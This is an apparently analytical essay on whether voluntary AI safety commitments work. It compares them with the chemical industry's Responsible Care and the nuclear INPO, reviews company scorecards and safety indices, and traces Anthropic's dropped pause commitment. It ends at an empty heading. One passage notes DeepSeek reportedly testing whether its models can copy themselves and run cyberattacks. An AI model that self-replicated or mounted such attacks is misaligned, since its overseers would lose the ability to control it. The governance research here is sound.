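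The preference for government control looks much weaker when people have to weigh it against other things. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025. Each person chose between pairs of invented proposals that varied in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or technology firms were in charge, and whether they were national or international. Putting safety first made people 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal, while putting government in charge made them only about three points more likely to do so. Americans, Britons, Germans and Chinese favoured government, Brazilians slightly favoured the firms, and Indians and South Africans had no clear preference. On average, people rated even the less popular options above the midpoint of the scale. At least in some countries,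 the public might therefore accept self-regulation by an industry that convinced them it was putting safety first. Lundgren and Tallberg did not test whether a company's promise would convince people of this.

A fairly cheap survey experiment could directly test whether voluntary commitments change support for AI laws. All participants would read about the risks of frontier AI. One group would read nothing about the companies, a second would read that one leading company has a safety framework, and a third would read that nearly all of them do. A fourth would read the third group's text along with a critic's reply that companies write the terms and can change them. Everyone would then rate two laws, a mild one that makes companies follow their own frameworks and a strict one that bars release until a public body approves the model. If commitments raise support for laws that copy them and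 lower support for laws that go further, the third group should support the mild law more than the first group does, and the strict law less. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in support from 65% to 60%, the study would need about 1,500 people per group, or 6,000 in all. It should include legislative staff if possible and ask again a few weeks later, since a reaction that fades in days will not stop a bill.

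It should also ask the first group what they assume companies already do. In an experiment in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), people imagined working at a company whose AI model they had come to believe had experiences of its own. The researchers told some of them that the company had safeguards against the model suffering, told others that it had none, and told the rest nothing. Among members of the public, 30% of those who heard of safeguards and 34% of those who heard nothing chose one of the two answers at the same end of a scale from support to opposition, compared with 60% of those who heard there were no safeguards. The subject is far from bioweapons, but if people also take safeguards against those for granted, announcing a framework may change few minds, and the news that a company has dropped one could change many.

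### Responsible Care and the chemical industry

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of the American public with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. Most people did not distinguish one company from another, so the large companies realised they could not solve the problem on their own. In 1989 their trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, introduced a programme called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership.

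The programme had much in common with today's safety frameworks. Its six codes contained more than 100 management practices, but they specified what a company should have in place rather than how far it should cut pollution. Companies set their own targets. Each year they assessed their own progress, and the chief executive signed the result. A board member described the association's approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Its policy was to expel members that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never expelled one.

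In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox tested whether members of Responsible Care became cleaner. They used a federal register of toxic emissions from 1987 to 1996, covering 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 firms, and weighted each chemical by its toxicity. They then estimated how much a facility of a given size and line of business would normally emit, and scored each facility by how far its emissions were above or below that estimate. About 130 of the firms belonged to Responsible Care in 1990 and 160 in 1996. These were large firms that owned roughly a third of the facilities.

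Well-known firms joined more often, as one would expect since they had the most reputation to lose, and so did firms that polluted more than comparable ones. King and Lenox found no evidence that membership made firms improve faster. By 2002, Lenox said that members had improved significantly more slowly than the industry as a whole, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). An industry representative replied that the programme had since replaced its old codes with a modern management system and added mandatory security rules, which third parties would verify.

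The firms that joined may have been the ones that found it hardest to improve. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to rule this out with data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. They used instrumental variables, which are outside influences that make a firm more likely to join but should not otherwise affect how much its plants pollute. The results were still unfavourable to the programme. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) list this study and King and Lenox's among those that found voluntary pollution programmes counterproductive, but note that other economists have found some programmes quite effective.

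King and Lenox suggest how a voluntary industry programme could make things worse. When every company adopts the same code, outsiders find it harder to tell careful companies from careless ones. A careless company can join, cite its membership after an accident as proof that it followed accepted practice, and then relax because it is no longer under pressure. Frontier AI companies' safety frameworks are similar enough to offer the same protection. A buyer or legislator who knows only that a company has a framework knows very little about how dangerous its models are.

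The programme did better on accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), the same two economists studied 2,963 plants over the same years and found that membership reduced them. One possible reason is that a company pays for much of the damage when its own plant explodes, while its emissions mostly harm other people. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, in *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, put the industry's accident losses at $3 billion to $5 billion a year. If that explanation is right, voluntary AI commitments should work best against harms that would quickly embarrass or bankrupt the company responsible, such as a customer using its chatbot to plan an attack. They should do less to prevent harms that fall mostly on others or that outsiders could not trace to one developer.

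Researchers could discover all this only because the law had required plants to report their emissions since 1987, before Responsible Care began. If they had had only the companies' signed self-assessments, they might well have judged the programme a success. The criticism also seems to have done some good. Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* reports that a federal report credited King and Lenox's research with directly helping to improve the programme. From 2005, every member had to obtain independent certification.

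### When companies follow through

Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied which American industrial facilities kept their commitments to police their own compliance with environmental law. Facilities were more likely to follow through when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and when the facilities had made the commitment without an explicit threat of sanctions. Those with a poor record of obeying the law were significantly less likely to follow through. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can be useful but cannot replace enforcement that deters.

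Their result on threats can be reconciled with King and Lenox's conclusion that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions, because a threat that pushes a company into making a promise is different from a penalty for breaking it. A company that promises because a regulator is about to act may mainly want to stop the regulator, which it has done once it signs. A penalty for breaking the promise still gives the company a reason to comply after signing. On this reading, the worst combination is a pledge that a company makes at a government's urging and can ignore without consequences.

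The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is the usual example of self-regulation that works. American nuclear companies founded it after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, when they realised that an accident at any plant could ruin all of them. INPO inspects plants, gives operators report cards and spreads good practice. It relies mostly on peer pressure, but operators also have a financial reason to comply. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) describes how INPO's inspections affect the premiums that operators pay to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, an insurer they own together. The insurer will not sell a policy to an operator that leaves INPO.

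INPO can also turn to the government. It once got a plant owner's chief executive and chief operating officer dismissed by leaking damaging information to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can revoke an operator's licence. King and Lenox count two cases in which INPO chose to show the commission its assessment of a plant, one of which ended with an order to shut down. The Chemical Manufacturers Association of the 1990s had no comparable sanction, partly because antitrust law limits how far competitors can punish each other for breaking an agreement.

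Trout calls the result unusually effective self-regulation that substantially raised safety across the industry. This is probably right, but the evidence is mainly case histories and is weaker than the evidence against Responsible Care. All the American operators belong, so nobody can compare members with non-members. The government also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and those rules may explain some of the improvement. Trout works for a company that sells AI insurance, though the company did not fund the research. Trout argues that governments should require AI developers to insure against catastrophes, ideally through their own mutual insurer.

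### Do frontier AI companies meet the conditions?

Outside surveillance is the condition with the best evidence, and by late 2026 frontier companies met it only in part. Government institutes tested some models before release, but mostly because the companies let them. California's law gave outsiders something to check. Nobody published a yearly figure for every developer, comparable to a plant's toxic emissions, that critics could track. Such a figure would be hard to devise for the chance of a catastrophe.

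Independent checking might partly make up for this. *Beyond Training* (2026), an analysis of how to govern AI models while they are running, compares four kinds of regime and rates industry self-regulation the weakest. Self-regulation is the only regime that blocks any of the twenty measures considered. It blocks three, because their certificates mean little unless a trusted third party issues them. This result depends on a definition of self-regulation that excludes independent auditors and accredited laboratories, which an industry could set up. The chemical industry made certification compulsory about 16 years after Responsible Care began.

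Frontier AI companies were further from having sanctions that a member would fear. The Seoul text has none, and California's maximum fine is tiny compared with the cost of a frontier model. The Frontier Model Forum is the closest thing to the nuclear industry's INPO, but Trout thinks it has a very long way to go. An AI company that left the forum would not lose its insurance or its right to operate. A similar body with the power to enforce its rules would also need protection from antitrust law, since an agreement among the leading developers to hold back a product could look like a cartel.

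The threat of stricter law can substitute for some of this. Trout cites scholars who argue that INPO has stayed effective because the threat of more regulation never went away. The international call for mandatory testing in September 2026 posed such a threat to AI companies, but the voluntary White House accord followed within days. If officials react to AI pledges as they did to environmental ones in the Stanford experiments, accords like this will tend to weaken the threat that would give companies a reason to honor them.

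It is harder to judge how much an accident at one AI company would hurt the others. A disaster could bring regulation on all of them, and frightened business customers might stop using AI altogether. But customers might instead move to a competitor that looks safer, which would partly benefit the rest of the industry. At the time of Three Mile Island, utilities mostly sold power in separate territories, so they gained little when a neighbour was disgraced and could teach it to run a reactor properly without losing much themselves. AI companies compete for the same customers and staff, and safety knowledge can be hard to separate from knowledge of how to build a better model.

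Even complete exposure might not be enough to restrain companies, since those in Gan's model share it and still race. The nuclear operators also had a common interest, but they built an institution that could penalize careless members.

Nuclear operators built their system of self-regulation after the accident at Three Mile Island, as chemical companies did after Bhopal. Three Mile Island frightened the industry but was mild enough for it to survive and reform. The AI industry might get a similar warning, or it could organise itself without one. But a company that expects to learn from its first serious accident is assuming that the accident will be small enough to learn from, which is a bad assumption for the worst risks that the safety frameworks cover.

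## Scorecards of what companies did after promising

King and Lenox could test Responsible Care because the law made every plant report its emissions. AI companies file nothing comparable, so researchers checking whether they kept their promises mostly score what the companies publish. The scores are fairly low, and they depend heavily on who is grading and what the grader counts.

### The White House scorecard

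The most detailed scorecard covers the eight commitments that companies made to the White House. Seven companies signed in July 2023, eight more in September, and Apple in July 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all sixteen on public evidence up to the end of 2024. They broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, which required 480 decisions. Two team members made each decision independently and agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest. They counted only what companies had disclosed themselves, not leaks or press reports, so each company could control its own score.

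OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple scored lowest at 13%, and the average was 53%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven companies scored zero, including Palantir. The paper's detailed tables instead give Palantir full marks by default because it does not develop frontier models. This raises the average to 23% and leaves ten companies at zero.

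Insider threats show how the researchers turned a promise into a score. The companies had promised a "robust insider threat detection program", as strong as the protection they gave their most valuable trade secrets. The researchers awarded the point if a company had an insider threat detection programme for its models or AI services, regardless of how strong it was. Palantir got the point by default. Salesforce sells insider-threat detection to its customers but had not said that the detection covered its own AI systems, so it got zero. OpenAI also got zero, although its entry cites an article headlined "OpenAI is Hiring Someone to Investigate its Own Employees".

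Only Anthropic earned the point for insider risk. Wang and colleagues awarded it because the ASL-2 security standard in Anthropic's RSP included an insider risk programme, so they accepted one voluntary document as proof that the company had kept another promise. Neither Anthropic's point nor OpenAI's zero measures how hard it would be for an employee to steal the weights. The researchers accept that companies may have good reasons to keep quiet about security, but point out that at least one company met each of the three indicators on model weights, so the others could probably disclose more.

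Other points were easy to get. The average score for watermarking was 92%, largely because companies without audio or image models automatically received all four points. Every company got one point for describing what its model can do, which also serves as advertising, and another for joining a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. A company that made only text models therefore started with six points out of 30. Half of the 14 points in Palantir's table were given by default.

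The researchers also gave a company credit for good steps even when its other actions undercut them. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, even though its end-to-end encryption makes it impossible to detect child sexual exploitation on its platforms. The White House commitment mentioned only "protecting children", and the researchers came to doubt whether commitments this vague mean much. They want future pledges to be specific, suited to each kind of company, and backed by published evidence.

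### Why members of the Frontier Model Forum score higher

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, the leading companies' trade body, took the top six places, averaging 74% compared with 41% for the other ten companies. One explanation is that membership helps companies keep their promises. The Forum publishes technical reports partly to help with voluntary commitments, and it lets members exchange information about risks. The Forum may also make members embarrassed to lag behind each other, as the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations does with nuclear operators.

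The other explanation is that the Forum's founders were already likely to score well. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, the month they made their White House commitments. The July text covered models more powerful than any then available and used several signatories' products, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, as the standard of comparison. Its terms suited those companies better than they suited Salesforce or Palantir. Large developers also have more staff to write public documents and more critics who read them.

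The scoring favours members slightly, because the researchers accepted Forum membership as evidence for two indicators on sharing information. Without those indicators, members would average about 73% and the others 42%, so the gap would shrink only from 34 points to about 30.

Selection probably matters more than anything the Forum did, since the Forum was less than 18 months old when evidence collection ended. Inflection, which signed in July 2023 but was not a member, scored 37%, but it was also far smaller than the members. A better test would be to score Amazon and Meta, which joined in May 2024, on evidence from before and after that date. At the end of 2024 each scored 67%, lower than any of the founders, perhaps because they had spent less time in the Forum or were less committed to begin with.

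### Who published a framework after Seoul

The Seoul commitments are easier to check because signatories promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) gives the deadline as 10 February 2025. Nine days later, The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, announced that most of the sixteen original signatories, including Mistral, Meta and xAI, had not met every part of the promise. The group wants governments and civil society to stop companies "profiting from the reputational benefits of safety promises" they do not keep.

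A company could fail that test and still have published a framework. METR counted twelve frameworks by March 2025, including Meta's. xAI was late and still had only a draft, but it adopted a formal version by the end of the year.

Of the other eight signatories, IBM had summarised its existing governance practices and Samsung had published a safety framework for AI that runs on its devices, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list of the published documents. The other six had published nothing: Inflection, Mistral, Zhipu, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, and two Chinese companies that joined after the summit, MiniMax and 01.AI. Ten of the original sixteen signatories had published a framework for severe risks. One could excuse IBM or Inflection because they were hardly building frontier models by then, but that excuse is weaker for Mistral or Zhipu.

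The list had changed little by mid-2026, at least for the companies that graders still tracked. In July, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reported that Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had no framework, and urged Mistral to publish a full one.

Publishing a document was only part of the Seoul promise, which also covered thresholds and conditions for stopping. METR's comparison from December 2025 makes it possible to count how many had all of this at least on paper:

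| | Companies |
|---|---|
| Signed the Seoul commitments | 20 |
| Published a framework | 12 |
| Also set capability thresholds | 9 |
| Also had conditions for halting both release and development | 6 |

The six were Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and the Emirati company G42. Amazon and xAI had conditions for halting a release but none for halting development, and Cohere had neither. Two months later, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause.

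### How good the frameworks are

Before most of the frameworks existed, *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposed a way to judge them. The rubric has seven criteria and 21 indicators, with grades from A to F. The three researchers, who all worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, hoped it would encourage a "race to the top", but they did not use it to grade the companies.

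In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria covering how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it decides who is responsible. They work at SaferAI, which had already published its own ratings of AI companies. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

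The benchmark partly explains why these scores are so low. The researchers adapted it from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, following an earlier paper led by Simeon Campos, who also worked on the grading. In 2023 Campos complained that Anthropic stated no maximum acceptable risk, and the grading puts every company below 25% on defining one. This does not independently confirm his complaint, because he helped choose the criteria. But the researchers published a quotation and their reasoning for each of the 780 scores, so anyone who disagrees with a score can check the basis for it.

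They also calculated that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it copied its competitors' best practice on every criterion. Companies could therefore improve a great deal by adopting existing practices, but they would still fall well short of the benchmark.

The gap is widest for governance, where combining the companies' best practices would score 75% but the median company scores 20%. Only Anthropic described a senior risk officer in any detail, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. Immature science may excuse a vague threshold for bioweapons, but a company does not need new science to appoint an auditor or say who can veto a release. These arrangements would also make it harder for executives to overrule their safety staff, which may be why so few companies have written them down.

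Stelling and colleagues found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important actions, including a pause in development. This wording often makes it impossible to tell whether a company has broken its promise. Several companies also judge their own risks relative to what competitors have already released, which could let the whole industry lower its standards. The researchers concluded that the frameworks are more useful for improving companies' own risk management than for helping outsiders hold them to account.

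### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's index covers companies' testing, governance, public statements and record of harm as well as their frameworks. The July 2026 edition, the fourth, assesses nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence up to 3 June. Seven reviewers grade each area from A to F against absolute standards, choosing their own weights, and the institute averages the results. It does not publish each reviewer's grades.

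Only Meta's overall score rose between the July edition of the Future of Life Institute's index and the December 2025 edition, *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025).

| Company | Overall, Dec 2025 | Overall, July 2026 | Framework, Dec 2025 | Framework, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.08) | C (2.01) | C+ | C |
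| Meta | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai | D (1.12) | D- (0.88) | D- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.98) | D- (0.87) | F | D- |
| xAI | D (1.17) | F (0.65) | D+ | D |
| DeepSeek | D (1.02) | F (0.47) | F | F |
| Mistral | not graded | F (0.33) | not graded | F |

Some of these changes mean very little. OpenAI lost a letter grade over 0.03 of a point. The falls at xAI and DeepSeek are much larger, but the July edition also added two indicators, on safety incidents and military use. The top grade has changed little since the first edition in 2024. Anthropic got a C that year and the other five companies got D+ or lower, with Meta failing, according to *Future of Life Institute AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*, a forum post quoting IEEE Spectrum.

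Anthropic's framework grade rose from C+ to B- in the period when it gave up its commitment to pause, even though the reviewers criticised that decision and the Future of Life Institute told the company to reverse it. The institute also reported that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned similar pledges. Anthropic's grade probably rose because its new policy is more detailed and commits it to outside audits. A company can apparently improve its grade while dropping its most demanding commitment.

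At the other end, Z.ai and Alibaba each received a D- without having published a framework, which the institute attributed mostly to Chinese regulation. xAI had published one but received only a D. The institute found no procedure at xAI linking a crossed threshold to a release decision.

The Future of Life Institute, which grades the companies, also campaigns on AI policy. It organised the 2023 open letter for a six-month pause, and the news list on its *AI company safety practices fall short of public commitments* includes its multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation in early 2026. Its *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) had already used the results to argue that voluntary pledges are inadequate. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that several reviewers are prominent researchers and advocates with serious concerns about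 advanced AI. They include Stuart Russell and David Krueger.

The institute's views also directly affect the scores. The indicators include whether a company endorsed a statement on superintelligence that the institute organised in October 2025 and whether it answered the institute's survey. The five companies that answered took the first five places. This may be because more careful companies are more willing to answer, or because answers fill gaps that would otherwise lower the grade. Mistral, which did not answer, told Axios that the index penalises companies that release their models' weights, since their customers can add their own safety controls.

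These are reasons to distrust small differences and the exact letter grades, but they give less reason to doubt the overall pattern. SaferAI and the White House researchers, using different criteria, also found wide differences between companies and put Anthropic at or near the top.

### Limits of scoring from public evidence

DeepSeek got an F for risk assessment, but according to Zhang and colleagues it has reportedly tested whether its models can copy themselves and carry out cyberattacks. It did not publish the results. A grader can reasonably treat secret tests like missing ones, since outsiders cannot rely on a test they know nothing about. But the scores then measure openness at least as much as safety. For example, Anthropic's limit on how fast data can leave its systems would have received no credit if the company had never mentioned it, however well it protected the weights.

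Scores are likely to miss private restraint and to overstate the conduct of companies that write well about it. They detect legitimation more reliably, because a commitment has to be visible to reassure anyone. To measure conduct, a grader would need evidence such as security logs, the dates staff finished tests, and records of releases that someone tried to stop. Companies would have to provide this evidence voluntarily or be required to by law.

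Even good evidence of what companies did would not show that their promises caused it. Adobe got a point on the White House scorecard for forming an industry group on labelling the origin of digital content, but it formed the group in 2019, four years before it signed. The researchers' automated searches covered what each company had done since the beginning of 2023, so they could also find work from the months before the first pledges. King and Lenox could compare members of Responsible Care with non-members over ten years, but the White House scorecard assessed sixteen companies at one point in time, all of them signatories.

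The AI Safety Index includes two companies that never signed the Seoul commitments, Alibaba and DeepSeek. In July 2026 Alibaba scored almost the same as one signatory, Z.ai, and better than two others, xAI and Mistral. Signing did not guarantee a good grade, but two non-signatories are far too few to estimate what signing does. The comparison is also slightly circular because the index has an indicator for the Seoul commitments.

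Researchers could do better by scoring the same companies at several dates, starting before a pledge, and including similar companies that did not sign. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies report within six months what they did for each commitment and whether they would have done it anyway. Whether they would have done it anyway would be hard to check, but if a company had to name the decisions it changed, outsiders would at least have something specific to dispute.

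Scorecards may also change what companies do. OpenAI was the only company in the index that had published its full whistleblowing policy by summer 2025, and it did so after the press exposed the restrictive terms in it. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that its survey was already affecting discussions inside companies. But the easiest way to raise a score is often to publish another document. A ranking also gives the winner something to advertise. Anthropic came first in the two most recent gradings, with scores of 34% and C+. A customer or legislator who hears only that it came first will probably be more reassured than the graders intended.

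## Anthropic's pause commitment from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic made its promise to pause in September 2023, widened an exception to it a year later, and dropped it in February 2026 without ever having announced a pause. Because the company publishes a log of changes with its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), this promise is a better test of whether commitments last than scorecards, which compare many companies at one moment.

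### The promise and its exceptions

In the first RSP, Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to scale exceeded its ability to follow the safety procedures for the relevant safety level. It would test models every three months and after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which accounts for both computing power and improvements in training methods. If a model set off a warning and the next level's security measures were ready, Anthropic would activate them and continue training. If they were not ready, it would pause training and check whether the test had been too sensitive. If the model really was close to the next level, training would stay paused until Anthropic had defined that level and put its security measures in place. If a model had already reached the next level, Anthropic would lock down the weights, and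 senior executives would decide whether to delete them.

Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so it could afford a pause. It said it would not use the equal danger of other companies' models as an excuse not to pause, since doing so could start a "race to the bottom". The one exception was an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. Even then, Anthropic would consult governments and explain itself publicly as far as it could. The board could revise the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board, but Anthropic expected most revisions to be incremental.

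Anthropic called the pause "perhaps the most notable aspect" of its RSP in *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies.

In October 2024, Anthropic still introduced version 2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models that could cause a catastrophe unless it had adequate safeguards. But it had widened the exception. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes the version 2 text, under which Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another frontier developer "passes or is about to pass" a threshold without equivalent protection and so puts the world at serious risk. Anthropic reasoned that it would then add little to the danger. If it lowered its safeguards, it would have to acknowledge the overall risk, including the risk from its own models,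 and press the US government to regulate.

An ordinary competitor could now trigger an exception that had previously required something like a rogue state. Few developers had detailed safety frameworks in 2024, so Anthropic was likely to face a rival without equivalent safeguards by the time a pause became expensive.

| Version | If safeguards are not ready | If rivals are less careful |
|---|---|---|
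| 1.0 (September 2023) | Pause training or delay release | Loosen restrictions only in an extreme emergency |
| 2.0 (October 2024) | Pause training or delay release | May lower safeguards if a rival reaches a threshold without equivalent ones |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | Weigh the risks against the benefits and publish the reasoning | No duty to delay, unless Anthropic has a clear lead |

### What the promise achieved

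The policy had its clearest effect in May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections. Holden Karnofsky has given the most detailed account of how this happened. He had promoted policies of this kind from outside the company, then joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work mainly on the RSP.

Karnofsky believes that without something like the RSP, Anthropic's models would not have become as hard to jailbreak, meaning to trick into ignoring their safeguards. Researchers worked on the classifiers largely because the policy created pressure for them. Engineers had to fit the classifiers into the systems that serve customers and keep them fast and cheap. Other staff dealt with complaints about blocked questions and decided which customers deserved exemptions, and partner companies that offer Claude on their own platforms had to apply the same rules. Karnofsky believes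 that without a published goal that the leadership supported, some teams would have made this work a priority and others would not, and the protection would have been weak.

This resembles the hopeful outcome in Meyer and Rowan's theory, in which a formal commitment gives some staff bargaining power over others. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, took part in decisions across the company that might have weakened the protections. Karnofsky has a financial interest in Anthropic's reputation, but his account is more credible because he is frank about the policy's failures and unsure whether this goal was worth the effort.

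The promise apparently changed the conditions under which Anthropic released models, but there is much less evidence that it slowed the company down. Anthropic's 2026 list of the policy's successes included stronger safeguards and rivals' adoption of similar frameworks, but no delayed release or interrupted training run.

Anthropic also disclosed an eleven-month gap in its protective classifiers that it had not noticed earlier, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an ai.rud.is blog post on the company's latest assessment of its own risks. Under a voluntary policy, usually only the company itself can find such a failure.

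### Terms that Anthropic changed before they applied

Anthropic had already softened several terms of the RSP before it dropped the pause. In the first version, a model that succeeded half the time on a set of tests of autonomous action, such as acquiring resources, would have counted as ASL-3. In version 2, Anthropic concluded that abilities at this level did not call for ASL-3 and turned the threshold into a "checkpoint" that would prompt more testing and faster preparation but would not automatically trigger safeguards.

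On 31 March 2025, less than two months before releasing Opus 4 under ASL-3, Anthropic dropped its promise to define ASL-4 before training an ASL-3 model. Anthropic explained in the policy's changelog that dangerous abilities do not fall naturally into discrete levels, so it would instead reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. The same revision tightened the policy in one respect, adding a threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state build weapons. But it also freed Anthropic from having to write the ASL-4 stopping conditions that Hubinger had pointed to in 2023 when answering critics.

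On 14 May 2025, the same month it activated ASL-3, Anthropic narrowed the security standard to exclude all sophisticated insiders from the threats it covered, where before it had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. Anthropic argued that the danger at this level came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to result from a jailbreak than a theft. It also argued that few employees would be capable of stealing the weights.

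Each of these explanations is plausible, but Anthropic would probably not have narrowed the rule on insiders if the old one had been easy to meet. Karnofsky later wrote that some people had believed the company was aiming to stop even technically skilled employees with authorised access from stealing the weights, and that this would have been unrealistic in the time available. Anthropic publicly justified the change by saying the protection mattered little, without mentioning how hard it would have been to achieve.

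### Why Anthropic dropped the pause

Karnofsky led the work on version 3 and had pushed for the change for about a year. Karnofsky's reasons overlap with the company's, and together they amount to an argument that the original plan depended on events that never happened.

Under that plan, a model would cross a threshold, Anthropic would protect it, and the evidence of danger would help persuade other companies and governments to act. In practice, no model clearly crossed a threshold. By 2026 Claude passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high. A large laboratory trial that Anthropic supported did not settle the question either, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended. Karnofsky thought this uncertainty might last a long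 time, and that a company that paused during it would look alarmist while its competitors found it easier to raise money and recruit.

Anthropic had never fully defined the next level, but people generally understood it to mean protecting the weights from hackers working for governments. A report by the research organisation RAND, which Anthropic cites, describes security against the most capable states as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies. Karnofsky wrote that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the relevant capabilities within two years, but no way to have such protection ready by then without something close to a pause, perhaps one lasting years. Anthropic considered defining the higher levels to be easy to meet, but decided that this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

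Governments had not intervened either. Anthropic complained that they had moved slowly and come to care more about competitiveness and growth. It therefore expected that if it paused alone, less careful developers would set the pace, which is the collective action problem.

Karnofsky's last and most revealing reason is that the commitment put pressure on the people assessing the risks to find that a model had not crossed one of the higher thresholds, or that the safeguards were on track. If Anthropic declared that a model had crossed one, it would have to pause or slow down, which could do the company enormous damage. Karnofsky had felt this pressure personally, but did not think the assessors had made any unreasonable calls.

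This suggests that people inside Anthropic took the promise seriously, since an empty promise would not have frightened anybody. It also shows a weakness in any pledge that a company enforces against itself. The usual remedy is to have an outsider judge, as banks do with their audits. Karnofsky replied that suitable outsiders were hard to find, because many Anthropic employees have friends in the small field of AI safety and may become major donors to the nonprofits that could do the work. That is a real obstacle, but the company could have tried to set up an independent body before removing the pause commitment that made one necessary.

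The ambiguity of the tests is a weaker reason than it first appears. Anthropic also did not know whether Opus 4 had crossed the ASL-3 thresholds, but it applied the safeguards anyway. Uncertainty became a reason to change the policy only when Anthropic could not afford or build the safeguards required above the threshold.

### Who had relied on it

Critics mainly complained that people had relied on the promise when making decisions. In 2023, when a reader objected that the RSP did not say when Anthropic would stop, Hubinger replied that the conditions were "very clear" and accused the reader of not having read the policy. Mowshowitz reprints that exchange along with testimony from Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong. Habryka said that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the RSP bound the company, and that some had said they were ready to pause if they could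 not protect the weights from state-backed hackers. Another critic, Ruben Bloom, recalled hearing from staff in 2022 that Anthropic would not push the frontier of AI capabilities, and then hearing about the RSP after the company had gone back on that.

Hubinger replied that he had claimed only that the policy stated its conditions clearly, and had never said the conditions could not change. Anthropic had indeed always reserved the right to revise the text. Karnofsky accepted that people could easily have thought Anthropic had bound itself, and that the company was responsible for this impression. But he was surprised by how few specific examples people gave of plans that had depended on it.

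Anthropic itself described the pause as the RSP's most notable aspect, so readers could reasonably believe in it. There is less evidence about how people acted on that belief, and most of it comes from a small community around AI safety. That community matters to Anthropic more than its size suggests because the company hires from it. Habryka argued that the promise had given employees "social license" to work there and had quietened their critics. If he was right, the pause commitment made Anthropic's scaling seem legitimate for more than two years to people who were unusually worried about scaling.

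Habryka thought the old RSP was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it, but said that a company that breaks a promise should be held accountable. Mowshowitz took a similar view and gave Anthropic credit for announcing the change before it had to break the old terms. The dispute was mostly about whether Anthropic should have made the promise at all, and whether people should believe its future promises.

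Sophie Williams and Freund of the Centre for the Governance of AI reached a more favourable verdict in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. They began with a rather negative view of the update and became more positive as they studied it. They thought Anthropic had three options: keep the promise and fall behind, keep it and later use the escape clause, or drop it openly and offer something else. They preferred the last, partly because they had never considered a pause likely. They also thought that using the escape clause would have tempted the company to argue that its models added little danger even when they added a lot.

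They still expected the change to make Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. Breaking a famous promise would have drawn scrutiny from the public and perhaps from regulators, and a pause would have shown that the company believed its own warnings. A report that admits to high risk while justifying a release would not get the same reaction. They also worried that other companies would weaken their frameworks without adding anything in return. They argued that if only regulation can solve the collective action problem, Anthropic should be lobbying for it harder than it was.

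### What replaced the pause

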